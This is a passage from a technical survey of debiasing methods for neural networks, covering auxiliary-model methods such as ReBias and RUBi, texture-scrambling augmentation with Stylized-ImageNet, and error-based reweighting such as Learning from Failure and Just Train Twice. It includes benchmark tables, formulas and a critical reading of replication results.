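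Multiplying the two models' predictions is justified if the bias and the rest of the input are independent given the label. Clark and colleagues tested a case where they are not, using MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They added one marker that usually matched the label and another that showed whether the first was reliable, and gave the auxiliary model only the first. On examples where the first marker was random, the main model over-corrected, giving the marked class an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would give about 33%.

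LearnedMixin addresses this by multiplying $\log b$ by a weight that the main model computes for each example. Training can drive this weight to zero, which turns off the debiasing, so the LearnedMixin+H variant adds a penalty to discourage that.

Clark and colleagues tested the method on VQA-CP v2, a question-answering dataset in which the most common answer to each type of question differs between the training and test sets. For example, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is tennis in training and skiing in the test. Accuracy rose from 39.18% to 48.69% with LearnedMixin and to 52.05% with the added penalty, though they used the test set to choose the penalty's strength.

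*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) trains the auxiliary model at the same time as the main one and turns its output into a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, which multiplies the main model's scores. In the paper's example, where the question is what colour a banana is, the mask lowers the loss for a yellow banana from 0.22 to 0.06, so the network learns little from it, and raises the loss for a green one from 0.69 to 1.20. Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose from 38.46% to 47.11%, but the gain was very uneven. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 42.85% to 68.65%, while accuracy on questions with neither a yes/no nor a number answer stayed at about 43%.

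LearnedMixin and RUBi work mainly by changing how much each example contributes to training, so they depend on bias-free samples. If the auxiliary model confidently predicts every training label, the combined loss starts close to zero and provides little gradient for the main model to learn the signal.

### Results on images and video

Bahng and colleagues compared all four methods on Biased MNIST, a benchmark still in use, for instance in *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026). The main network has 7×7 filters. The correlation is the probability that a training image has its digit's usual background colour, so at a correlation of 0.997, 0.3% of the training images, or about 180, are bias-free.

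| Correlation | Plain training | HEX | LearnedMixin+H | RUBi | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 10.4% | 10.8% | 12.1% | 13.7% | 22.7% |
| 0.997 | 33.4% | 16.6% | 50.2% | 43.0% | 64.2% |
| 0.995 | 72.1% | 19.7% | 78.2% | 90.4% | 76.0% |
| 0.990 | 89.1% | 24.7% | 88.3% | 93.6% | 88.1% |

ReBias has clearly higher unbiased accuracy than the other methods at the two highest correlations. RUBi leads by 14 points at 0.995 and also leads at 0.990, where ReBias is slightly worse than plain training. ReBias's 31-point gain over plain training at 0.997 is less certain than it looks, because plain training's average over three runs has a standard error of 12.1 points at that correlation.

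The table does not show that LearnedMixin+H does poorly on test images coloured like the training set. At a correlation of 0.997, its accuracy on these images was 6.7%, while all the other methods except HEX stayed at or near 100%. The over-correction that Clark and colleagues found in the simple product may explain this. If the auxiliary model always supplies the answer 7 for green backgrounds during training, the network can learn to rate 7 as unlikely there. It then fails on sevens with green backgrounds when used without the auxiliary model.

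The differences were smaller on real photographs. Bahng and colleagues trained ResNet18 on nine broad classes from ImageNet, with BagNet18 as the auxiliary model. No unbiased version of these photographs exists, so they grouped the images into nine clusters by texture and averaged accuracy over the combinations of class and cluster, which gives more weight to rare combinations such as a crab on grass. ReBias raised this measure from 88.8% to 90.5%, with a standard error of 1.7 points, so the gain could be noise. Its rise from 24.9% to 29.6% on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that ImageNet-trained networks tend to get wrong, is more convincing. Training on Stylized-ImageNet, a set of restyled images covered in the next section, improved neither figure.

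BagNet18 alone scored 65.9% on the cluster measure, compared with about 11% for guessing. Either the clusters miss much of the texture bias, or small patches contain a good deal of the signal and BagNet18 has poor precision, meaning that it captures much more than the bias. In the second case, a stronger penalty would do harm.

For video, Bahng and colleagues trained on ten actions from Kinetics, a dataset in which the scene often reveals the action, and tested on Mimetics, in which mimes perform the same actions without the usual objects or places. With plain training, a network that could use movement scored 54.5% on Kinetics and 18.9% on Mimetics. The frame-by-frame network did almost as well, scoring 50.7% and 18.4%, which suggests that the first network made little use of movement. ReBias raised the Mimetics score to 22.4% without lowering the Kinetics score. RUBi and LearnedMixin+H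 reduced the Mimetics score to 13.4% and 11.4%, close to guessing, and also lost most of the accuracy on Kinetics. Bahng and colleagues suggest that altering the predictions disrupts training when the task is already hard. The improvement with ReBias is probably real, but the network still misclassifies more than three quarters of the mimed actions.

### HEX on a bias it was not built for

HEX illustrates the risk of designing for the wrong kind of bias. Its co-occurrence counts describe texture, but the backgrounds in Biased MNIST are flat colours with no texture. At best, the counts could reflect how bright a background is.

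Poor recall alone would leave HEX about as accurate as plain training, but HEX scored 24.7% against 89.1% at a correlation of 0.990, and 66.6% against 100% even on test images coloured like the training set. So HEX must have removed or disrupted something useful. The texture block may have picked up part of the digit. When Wang and colleagues tested the block on a mixture of four digit collections, its features identified the source collection 73.8% of the time and the digit 16.1% of the time, against 10% for guessing the digit. An ordinary network layer in its place identified the digit 44.7% of the time, so the block's precision is good but not perfect. They report that HEX slightly lowers accuracy on plain MNIST because the block picks up some digit information. They also report that HEX's training accuracy can fluctuate dramatically, which is another possible cause of the low scores.

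The loss of accuracy was much smaller in the *Learning from Failure* experiments on Colored MNIST, whose figures Mucsányi and colleagues reprint. With 5% bias-free examples, HEX reached 70.44% accuracy, about seven points below plain training. With 0.5%, it reached 41.38%, about six points above plain training. These results are closer to what poor recall alone would produce. Specifying the bias wrongly can therefore reduce accuracy very little or eliminate most of it, and the designer cannot tell from the training set which will happen.

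### An attempt to reproduce ReBias

Chakraborty and Das ran the published code unchanged on Biased MNIST and described their results as within 1% of the originals. That is roughly true for ReBias, which scored 21.11% at a correlation of 0.999 and 61.99% at 0.997, about two points lower than Bahng and colleagues reported. But plain training reached 48.55% at 0.997 instead of the original 33.4%, which cuts the advantage of ReBias from 31 points to 13. RUBi scored 65.81% at 0.995, down from the original 90.4% and below plain training, so its lead over ReBias at that correlation also disappeared.

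They also tried weaker biases. From a correlation of 0.990 down to 0.85, plain training was consistently ahead of ReBias, always by less than half a point. ReBias seems to help only when bias-free samples are very scarce, at least on a task this easy. (A later section follows it down to a share of 0%.)

Their attempt to train ReBias on ImageNet failed because the gradients exploded after the first pass through the data, and no change of settings fixed this. Their graphics card could only fit batches of 16 images, while the original experiments used batches of 128. Bahng and colleagues confirmed to them that HSIC needs large batches. Adding up gradients over several small batches does not help, because HSIC is computed by comparing images within a batch.

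Two further details weaken the comparison between methods. Chakraborty and Das report that the LearnedMixin in the published code does not combine predictions as the original does, and that RUBi also needed changes to work on images alone. Bahng and colleagues report in their appendix that switching to a different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, raised ReBias's average on Biased MNIST from 61.9% to 68.0%. This 6.1-point gain is larger than ReBias's average lead of 2.5 points over RUBi in the original results.

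### Recent work on language and robots

Researchers still design auxiliary models to capture known biases, now mostly to debias models that handle text. Visual question answering remains a common case, and language bias persists in larger models. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) reports that in models such as Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, expectations from language can override what is in the image.

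Zhao and Jiang (2026), in *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias*, find that the usual question-only model misses part of the bias in counting questions. In VQA-CP v2, "2" is a very frequent training answer to these questions, and networks overuse it. On test questions where the question-only model and the full model gave the same answer, the full model's score for that answer was higher by an average of 5.65 for counting questions, but by only 0.93 for others. Zhao and Jiang trace the excess to the image features, where examples with the answer "2" activate a particular unit more strongly than they should. For counting questions, they therefore use an auxiliary model that receives both the image and the question. This model captures more of the bias, but it could also learn to count, and so capture valid cues as well. They argue that it need not separate good cues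 from bad ones, because the aim is to balance the training between frequent and rare answers.

Methods that correct a trained model each time it answers have the opposite problem. They run the model again on a blank or noisy image, treat the resulting scores as the language bias, and subtract them. *MAGIC* (2026) points out that the subtraction also removes some of the real image's contribution, and adds a step to restore it.

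Length is a simpler bias to isolate. Reward models, which score a language model's responses to imitate human preferences, tend to favour long ones. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict the reward model's scores from response length alone, then trains the reward model to be uncorrelated with those predictions, switching between the two every eight steps. The method closely resembles ReBias, but uses ordinary correlation instead of HSIC. Accuracy rose on pairs where people had preferred the shorter response and fell on pairs where they had preferred the longer one, and overall accuracy fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues attribute the overall drop to the reward model giving up a shortcut, since people preferred the longer response in 58% of the test pairs. Some of the drop could also come from losing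 useful information, if people sometimes prefer a longer response because it is more complete.

In robotics, *LangForce* (2026) applies the idea to a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its auxiliary branch receives only the images, so it captures the actions that can be predicted from the scene alone.

For sentence-pair tasks like MNLI, the corresponding auxiliary model is a hypothesis-only model, which reads only the second sentence of each pair. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) used one on SNLI, a similar dataset. The main model's rate of agreement with it fell from 49.85% to 45.00%, while accuracy fell from 89.30% to 89.10%. This is weak evidence of debiasing. Despite the paper's title, the method doesn't multiply the models' predictions. It gives less weight to every example on which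 the auxiliary model is confident, including those it gets wrong, which are the bias-free samples that training most needs.

A network trained on a dataset with a known bias does not necessarily use that bias. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model propose suspicious text patterns, then edit each pattern out of example sentences and check whether a classifier's prediction changes. For classifiers trained on MNLI, this test confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, which was unaffected by cues for contradiction that BERT relied on. An auxiliary model designed to capture those cues would have had little to correct in RoBERTa.

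## Augmentation that scrambles texture

A designer who knows that the bias is texture can also change the training images instead of the network. If each image gets a new texture, chosen independently of its class, texture no longer predicts the label and the network has to use other features. This can work even when the dataset has no bias-free samples, whereas reweighting cannot. For example, if every cat in a dataset has fur, repainting the images produces cats without it, and the designer supplies the knowledge that they should still be labeled as cats.

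### Making Stylized-ImageNet

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) repainted the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. They gave each photograph the style of one painting, drawn at random from 79,434, and kept its label.

The repainting method is AdaIN, short for adaptive instance normalisation. A pretrained network turns the photograph and the painting into feature maps, each of which records how strongly one visual pattern occurs at each position. Let $x$ be a feature map of the photograph and $s$ the same map for the painting, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ taken over all positions. AdaIN computes

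$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x,s) = \sigma(s)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(s),$$

and a second network turns the result back into an image. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, explain that these means and standard deviations capture much of an image's style. They measure how much of a pattern the image contains but not where it is. Swapping them changes colours and surfaces. The places where a pattern is stronger than average stay where they were, so the large contours mostly survive.

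*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) extends the technique to networks that assign a class to every pixel, and transfers styles to separate cells of an image.

### The cue-conflict experiment

To test whether a network follows shape or texture, Geirhos and colleagues made images in which the two disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 textures, in 16 categories, to get 1,280 images. Four standard networks classified all the originals correctly. The test images were made with a different, slower style-transfer method than AdaIN, so that a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet could not benefit from having been trained on AdaIN's output.

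In this literature, "shape bias" and "texture bias" describe a network's preference and not a property of the data. Shape bias is

$$\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}},$$

where the two counts are the answers that match the image's shape and its texture. Answers that match neither drop out. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18, had one of 22.1%, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. After training on Stylized-ImageNet alone, ResNet-50's shape bias was 81%.

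The effect on ordinary photographs depended on how Geirhos and colleagues used the stylised images. The detection score in the last column measures how well a network locates objects in Pascal VOC, a separate dataset.

| Training images for ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13% | 70.7 |
| Stylised only | 60.18% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.59% | 74.0 |
| Both, then fine-tuning on ordinary | 76.72% | 75.1 |

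The 16-point loss is in ordinary ImageNet accuracy, which is not the same as unbiased accuracy. If texture also predicts the class in the test photographs, a network that stops using texture should lose some accuracy there. The gain of 0.59 points in the last row is weak evidence for stylising, since that network also went through two extra rounds of training. Detection improves more, which makes sense because the task is to draw a box around an object's outline.

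Stylising removes a bias only if four conditions hold, and each can fail. The harmful cue must be texture, the style transfer must remove it, the same process must preserve the signal the classifier needs, and the altered images must be realistic enough for the network to apply what it learns to real ones.

### Whether networks rely on texture

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict images favoured texture. Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the object fills only part of it, and a convolutional network pools evidence from all positions. The textures also contain colour and pieces of shape. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues took the textures from pictures of many copies of the object side by side, so a "bottle texture" contains the shapes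 of bottles. Human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have biased them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues also distinguish preference from reliance. When cues conflict, a network can follow one because it is more conspicuous, even though the network could do well without it. They therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the blocks, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They weakened texture with an edge-preserving smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task. For both the networks and the people, the table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of their own accuracy on the originals.

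| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the standard network relies mainly on local shape. Comparisons within a column seem sound, and they show that people cope better than a standard ResNet-50 with every kind of damage. Comparing columns is riskier because the treatments differ in strength. By the paper's own measures, a typical setting of the smoothing filter preserved 52% of the texture, while shuffling the 6 × 6 grid preserved only 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges between blocks, which could confuse a network for reasons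 unrelated to shape.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the treatments on one scale. They described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculated $J$, the spread between the 16 categories divided by the spread within them. The damage that a treatment does is then

$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{treated}}}{J_{\text{clean}}},$$

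so a value of 0.5 means that the treatment halved the ratio. They weakened texture with a blur and shape with a smooth warping of the image. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under the blur than under the warping, which reverses Burgert and colleagues' ranking.

The calibration may not have caused the reversal. Jiang and colleagues also replaced both treatments, and at representative settings without any matching, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy under the blur than under the warping. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64.13% of its accuracy under the blur and 72.27% under the warping. The blur also softens fine contours, and it reduced one of their two measures of shape to 57% of its original value. Their result is therefore consistent with a network that relies on fine detail of any kind, including the local shape that Burgert and colleagues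 had in mind. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to these treatments, networks and features.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) find further problems with how the cue-conflict test is scored. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The test also considers only some of the classes that a network can choose from. When Kim and colleagues allowed all of them, convolutional networks on average identified the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so the shape bias depends on a minority of their answers. People also often disagreed about what the textures were.

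Their replacement shows shape and texture in separate images. The shape images come from ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and the texture images from ten that people recognise by texture, such as brain coral. A network's score for each cue is the average of $1/r$, where $r$ is the rank it gives the correct class. Texture's share of ResNet-50's total score was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old images. That supports Burgert and colleagues' claim that the network has no strong preference for texture, though it isn't evidence about local shape. The lower share may also be partly due to the design, since Kim and colleagues picked classes and images to make both cues easy to recognise.

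The criticism of the cue-conflict images has held up, but the ranking of local shape above texture has not. A standard ResNet-50 uses both local shape and texture, and how much it appears to use each depends on the test.

Researchers agree more widely that the preference for texture is not built into convolutional networks. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained networks on large letters made of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. This is some evidence against the idea that texture misleads networks because it is easier to learn, at least in this simple case. On ImageNet, they found that part of the preference came from the usual practice of training on random crops, which often cut off an object's outline. Using central crops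 instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%.

### When the bias is a background or a gender

A dataset may have a bias other than texture, even if the network trained on it relies heavily on texture. In UrbanCars, the task is to tell urban cars from country cars, and a training image's background matches its class with probability 0.95 (*Inference Dynamics*, 2026). A model that uses only the background therefore classifies about 95% of the training images correctly.

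Stylising a photograph of an urban car in front of a row of buildings turns brick and asphalt into brushstrokes but leaves the roofline, windows, kerb and outline of the car in place. The painting that supplies the style is chosen at random, and the label stays the same. As long as the network can still tell buildings from trees by their outlines, predicting the class from the background is correct on the same 95% of images as before, so stylising doesn't push the network to use the car. If the background matched the class in every image, the background would also predict every stylised image's label. Stylising helps only to the extent that the network recognises the background by its texture, as it might with the water in Waterbirds.

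The network may even come to rely more on the background. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested methods on UrbanCars and ImageNet, where images contain several misleading cues at once, and found that reducing a network's reliance on one cue increased its reliance on others.

Stylising would probably work worse on the BFFHQ face dataset, where the signal is age and the bias is gender. It could erase much of the signal, because wrinkles and grey hair are fine texture and colour. Hairstyle and the outline of the jaw, which often reveal gender, would largely survive.

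### When texture remains, or is the signal

Geirhos and colleagues checked whether style transfer removes texture by training BagNets, the networks that ReBias uses as auxiliary models and that see only small patches of an image, on the original and style-transferred versions of ImageNet. Each network was tested on the version it was trained on. The scores below are top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses.

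| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, patches 9 pixels wide | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet, patches 17 pixels wide | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, patches 33 pixels wide | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |

Very small patches are almost enough to classify ordinary photographs but far from enough for stylised ones, so the style transfer removes most of the local texture. Some local cues remain, since a network limited to 33-pixel patches still reaches 48.9% accuracy on stylised images, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Some of that accuracy probably comes from local shape, such as an eye, which the experiment cannot separate from leftover texture.

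Thoroughly removing texture is a mistake if the class depends on texture. Brochu (2019) stylised four smaller datasets and tested a 34-layer ResNet on ordinary images in *Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods*. The last two rows show top-5 accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary training | Stylised only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six types of dice | 99.94% | 99.76% | 99.97% |
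| Cats and dogs | 99.15% | 97.77% | 99.07% |
| 120 dog breeds | 94.58% | 85.54% | 92.63% |
| 101 dishes | 92.90% | 77.00% | 89.73% |

Training on stylised images lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points for dice, which differ in shape, but by 16 points for food, where the classes include five kinds of soup. All four networks were trained on stylised images and tested on ordinary ones, so that change alone does not explain the difference. The more likely reason is that colour and texture help distinguish dishes and dog breeds. Adding the ordinary images to the training set recovered most of the loss, but not all of it.

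This problem affects whole fields. Burgert and colleagues applied their test to networks trained on medical and satellite images. The medical networks depended mostly on colour, and the satellite networks lost much more accuracy than those for everyday photographs when texture was smoothed. Farmland and residential areas, for example, differ in their repeating patterns, and neither has a characteristic outline. Because AdaIN replaces colour along with texture, stylising would damage the main cue in both medical and satellite images. The medical networks' reliance on colour may partly reflect a bias, since tissue stains could differ between hospitals. But colour is also a genuine diagnostic cue in dermatology and in the study of tissue samples, and a method that scrambles all colour removes that cue along with any bias.

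Texture is sometimes the signal a classifier should use, with shading as the bias. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tasks such as identifying fabrics, ground surfaces and tissue. They split each image into components, from gradual changes in brightness to fine detail. Networks based most of their decisions on a few of the coarsest components, which carry shading and camera effects, although the finer ones predicted the class better. Deleting the coarsest components from training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary test images and up to 40% on images with artificial fog. Stylising a fabric image would replace the weave and could well leave the shading behind.

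### Realism, and what makes networks robust

Bahng and colleagues, who used the nine-class version of ImageNet from the previous section, warn that generating images to counter a bias can fail because the images aren't realistic enough. Their own results may be an example, even though texture is the bias they set out to reduce. "Texture-unbiased" below is their cluster measure, which gives more weight to rare combinations of class and texture. The backgrounds of the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A often mislead networks, and ImageNet-C contains photographs with noise, blur and similar corruptions.

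| Training of ResNet18 | Ordinary | Texture-unbiased | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.8% | 88.8% | 24.9% | 54.2% |
| With stylised images | 88.4% | 86.6% | 24.6% | 61.1% |

Accuracy on the rare combinations fell by 2.2 points, almost as much as ordinary accuracy, which fell by 2.4. If stylising had made the network less dependent on texture, accuracy on the rare combinations should have risen, or at least fallen noticeably less. Bahng and colleagues' figures suggest instead that the network became slightly worse at real photographs in general, as would be expected if it spent part of its training on pictures unlike them. It could also have lost useful texture cues. The ImageNet-A score hardly changed, which fits the point about backgrounds.

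More natural changes to the images can have a similar effect on shape bias. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for longer with colour distortion, blur, noise and larger crops, which raised its shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2% without any paintings. But ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, and they found about the same trade-off between shape bias and accuracy as with stylised images.

The clear gain in the nine-class results is on corrupted images. Geirhos and colleagues had also found that joint training reduced their error score on ImageNet-C, from 76.7 to 69.3, and they credited the network's greater use of shape. Ordinary images seem necessary for this benefit, since *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) reports that training on stylised images alone worsens ImageNet-C performance by 2.3 points.

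Mummadi and colleagues tested the explanation by raising shape bias in a different way. They trained ResNet18 on 20 ImageNet classes with several kinds of additional images, including edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings of an image's contours, without surface texture. The middle column shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape.

| Additional training images | Classified by shape | Accuracy on corrupted images |
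|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 64.69% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 77.64% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.01% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 71.81% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 78.96% |

The edge maps made the network slightly less robust than plain training did, although they should have helped more than the stylised photographs if shape bias caused robustness. The most robust network also had a fairly low shape bias. The comparison is not quite even, because Mummadi and colleagues gave edge maps only a hundredth of the usual weight in the second stage of training. But stylised edge maps had the same small weight and still raised accuracy by almost ten points over plain edge maps, so the variety of styles must account for most of the benefit. Taking the styles from other photographs in the same dataset worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings.

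This is fairly strong evidence against the original explanation, at least for corruptions such as noise and blur. It also means that a better ImageNet-C score is poor evidence that a method has removed texture bias.

In a further experiment, Mummadi and colleagues took a plainly trained network, froze its filters and used stylised images to adjust only the scaling and shifting of its features. The number of cue-conflict images that it classified by shape rose from 63 to 130 out of 400. They conclude that the network had already learned features for shape during plain training but gave them little weight.

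## Selecting bias-free samples by the errors of a biased model

Restricted auxiliary models and stylised images help only if somebody knows what kind of bias a dataset has. Another family of methods replaces that knowledge with an assumption about how networks learn. If a bias is malignant because its cue is easier to learn than the signal, a network should learn the bias first. Early in training, it should then misclassify mainly the samples on which the bias gives the wrong answer. Those errors can be used to identify the bias-free samples, whatever the bias is, and to give them more weight when training a second network.

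Nam and colleagues describe this as human knowledge that takes little effort to provide, since the user only has to judge whether the bias behaves in this way. They also assume that the training set contains some bias-free samples.

Their evidence that networks learn a malignant bias first comes from tracking the training loss separately for aligned and bias-free samples. On Colored MNIST, with the digit as the label, the loss on aligned images dropped quickly to almost zero. The loss on bias-free images rose at first and began to fall only once the aligned loss was close to zero. The rise makes sense if the network is learning the colour rule, because as it associates green more strongly with 7, it assigns a lower probability to the correct label for a green 3. When colour was the label, and the bias was therefore benign, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable. The same contrast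 appeared on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

Nam and colleagues connect this to earlier research on labelling errors, which found that networks fit the common patterns in correctly labelled samples before they fit samples with random labels. Tools for handling wrong labels can therefore be used for debiasing too. But a high loss early in training can have at least two causes, since the sample may be mislabelled or may lack the bias.

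### Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side, a biased model and a main model. The biased model minimises the generalised cross entropy,

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p_y) = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the labelled class and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross entropy $\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y$. The two losses have closely related gradients with respect to the weights $\theta$:

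$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{GCE}}{\partial \theta} = p_y^{\,q}\, \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial \theta}.$$

With $q = 0.7$, the factor $p_y^{\,q}$ is about 0.93 for a sample at $p_y = 0.9$ and about 0.20 for one at $p_y = 0.1$. Samples that the model already classifies well therefore keep nearly their full influence, while those with low $p_y$ lose most of theirs.

The effect is largest for confident errors. Under ordinary cross entropy, the gradient on the labelled class's score is proportional to $1 - p_y$, so a sample with $p_y = 0.01$ produces a gradient about ten times as large as one with $p_y = 0.9$. Under the generalised version, the first sample's gradient is less than half the second's. Once the biased model has started to rely on colour, the green 3s can do little to correct it.

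The main model uses ordinary cross entropy, with each sample's loss multiplied by

$$W = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_B}{\mathrm{CE}_B + \mathrm{CE}_D},$$

where $\mathrm{CE}_B$ is the biased model's loss on the sample and $\mathrm{CE}_D$ is the main model's. For every batch, training goes through the same steps:

1. Update the biased model with the generalised cross entropy.
2. Compute both models' ordinary losses on each sample, and from them $W$.
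3. Update the main model with the weighted loss.

Consider an invented training set with 995 aligned images and 5 bias-free ones. Partway through training, the biased model has a loss of 0.05 on each aligned image and 3 on each bias-free image, while the main model's losses are 0.5 and 1. The weights are then

$$W_{\text{aligned}} = \frac{0.05}{0.55} \approx 0.09, \qquad W_{\text{bias-free}} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75.$$

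The aligned images have a total weight of about 90.5 and the bias-free images 3.75, so the bias-free images make up about 4% of the total, compared with 0.5% in plain training.

That share depends heavily on the biased model. If its loss on aligned images were 0.001, the bias-free images would have about 65% of the weight. If the model had instead memorised the five bias-free images, with a loss of 0.05 on them too, their share would be about 0.3%, which is less than in plain training. Without any bias-free images, their share is zero under every formula, because weighting can only change the emphasis on existing images.

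On Colored MNIST with a bias-free share of 0.5%, Learning from Failure raised unbiased accuracy from 35.34% to 63.39%. Group DRO, which was trained with bias labels for every image, reached 59.67%. Learning from Failure's improvement seems to come from the main model having stopped using colour to predict the digit. Its accuracy was 63.49% on the bias-free test images alone, which implies about 62.5% on the aligned ones, so the usual colour no longer helped it. The shortage of useful images probably keeps accuracy far below the 96% of a network trained on unbiased data, since the method puts much of its emphasis on about 300 of them.

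This result depends on the generalised cross entropy. At a share of 1%, the method reached 74.01% accuracy with it, but only 49.90% when the biased model used ordinary cross entropy, no better than plain training. With ordinary cross entropy, the biased model also learns something about shape and classifies about half of the bias-free images correctly, so its errors no longer identify them reliably.

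Nam and colleagues found gains on photographs too. For hair colour in CelebA, with gender as the bias attribute, unbiased accuracy rose from 70.25% to 84.24%. On BAR, the dataset of actions in typical places, test accuracy rose from 51.85% to 62.98%. This is surprising because BAR's training set should contain almost no bias-free images. One explanation is that aligned images follow the bias to different degrees, and the network still learns about the action from the less typical ones.

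### Just Train Twice

Training two networks in step is delicate, and Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a simpler procedure:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but only for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect every training sample that it misclassifies into an *error set*.
3. Train a new network on all the data, repeating each sample in the error set a fixed number of times.

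On Waterbirds, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% with plain training to 86.7%, compared with 78.0% for Learning from Failure. It closed 75% of the gap between plain training and group DRO, on average across two image and two text datasets. These results depend on settings chosen with bias-labelled validation data, a requirement discussed in a later section.

Liu and colleagues then used the bias labels to check which images the first network had selected. The error set contained 87.5% of the training set's waterbirds on land. These images made up 19.1% of the error set, compared with only 1.2% of the training set. The other shares below are calculated from Liu and colleagues' over-representation figures and the make-up of the dataset.

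| Group | Share of training set | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land (bias-free) | 1.2% | 19% |
| Landbirds on water (bias-free) | 4% | 27% |
| Waterbirds on water (aligned) | 22% | 53% |
| Landbirds on land (aligned) | 73% | 1.5% |

More than half of the selected images are therefore aligned. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first network misclassifies many waterbirds because there are few of them. Giving these images extra weight still helps, since worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% without it. So part of the method's success on Waterbirds comes from correcting class imbalance, which is a different problem from the bias.

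When Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The selection has to get the group proportions roughly right, but it can be quite wrong about individual samples.

The error set has to stay fixed, or nearly so. When Liu and colleagues recomputed it from the second network every 10 passes, worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50. A network that has just trained on the bias-free samples stops misclassifying them, so they drop out of the set and training emphasizes other samples instead.

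### How memorisation hides the bias-free samples

A large network eventually fits every training sample, including the ones that don't follow the bias, which would leave Just Train Twice with an empty error set. Stopping the first network's training early avoids this, but it is hard to know when to stop. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and lower at 20 and 100.

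Generalised cross entropy reduces the influence of bias-free samples on the biased model but does not eliminate it. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, argue that these samples act as noise when a model is meant to learn the bias. To measure the harm, they used bias labels to remove 80% of the bias-free images from the biased model's training data, while the main model kept all of them. On the BFFHQ face dataset, with 1% of the training images bias-free, this raised the main model's unbiased accuracy from 62.10% to 79.36%. The biased model used ordinary cross entropy, so the deletion alone accounts for the rise.

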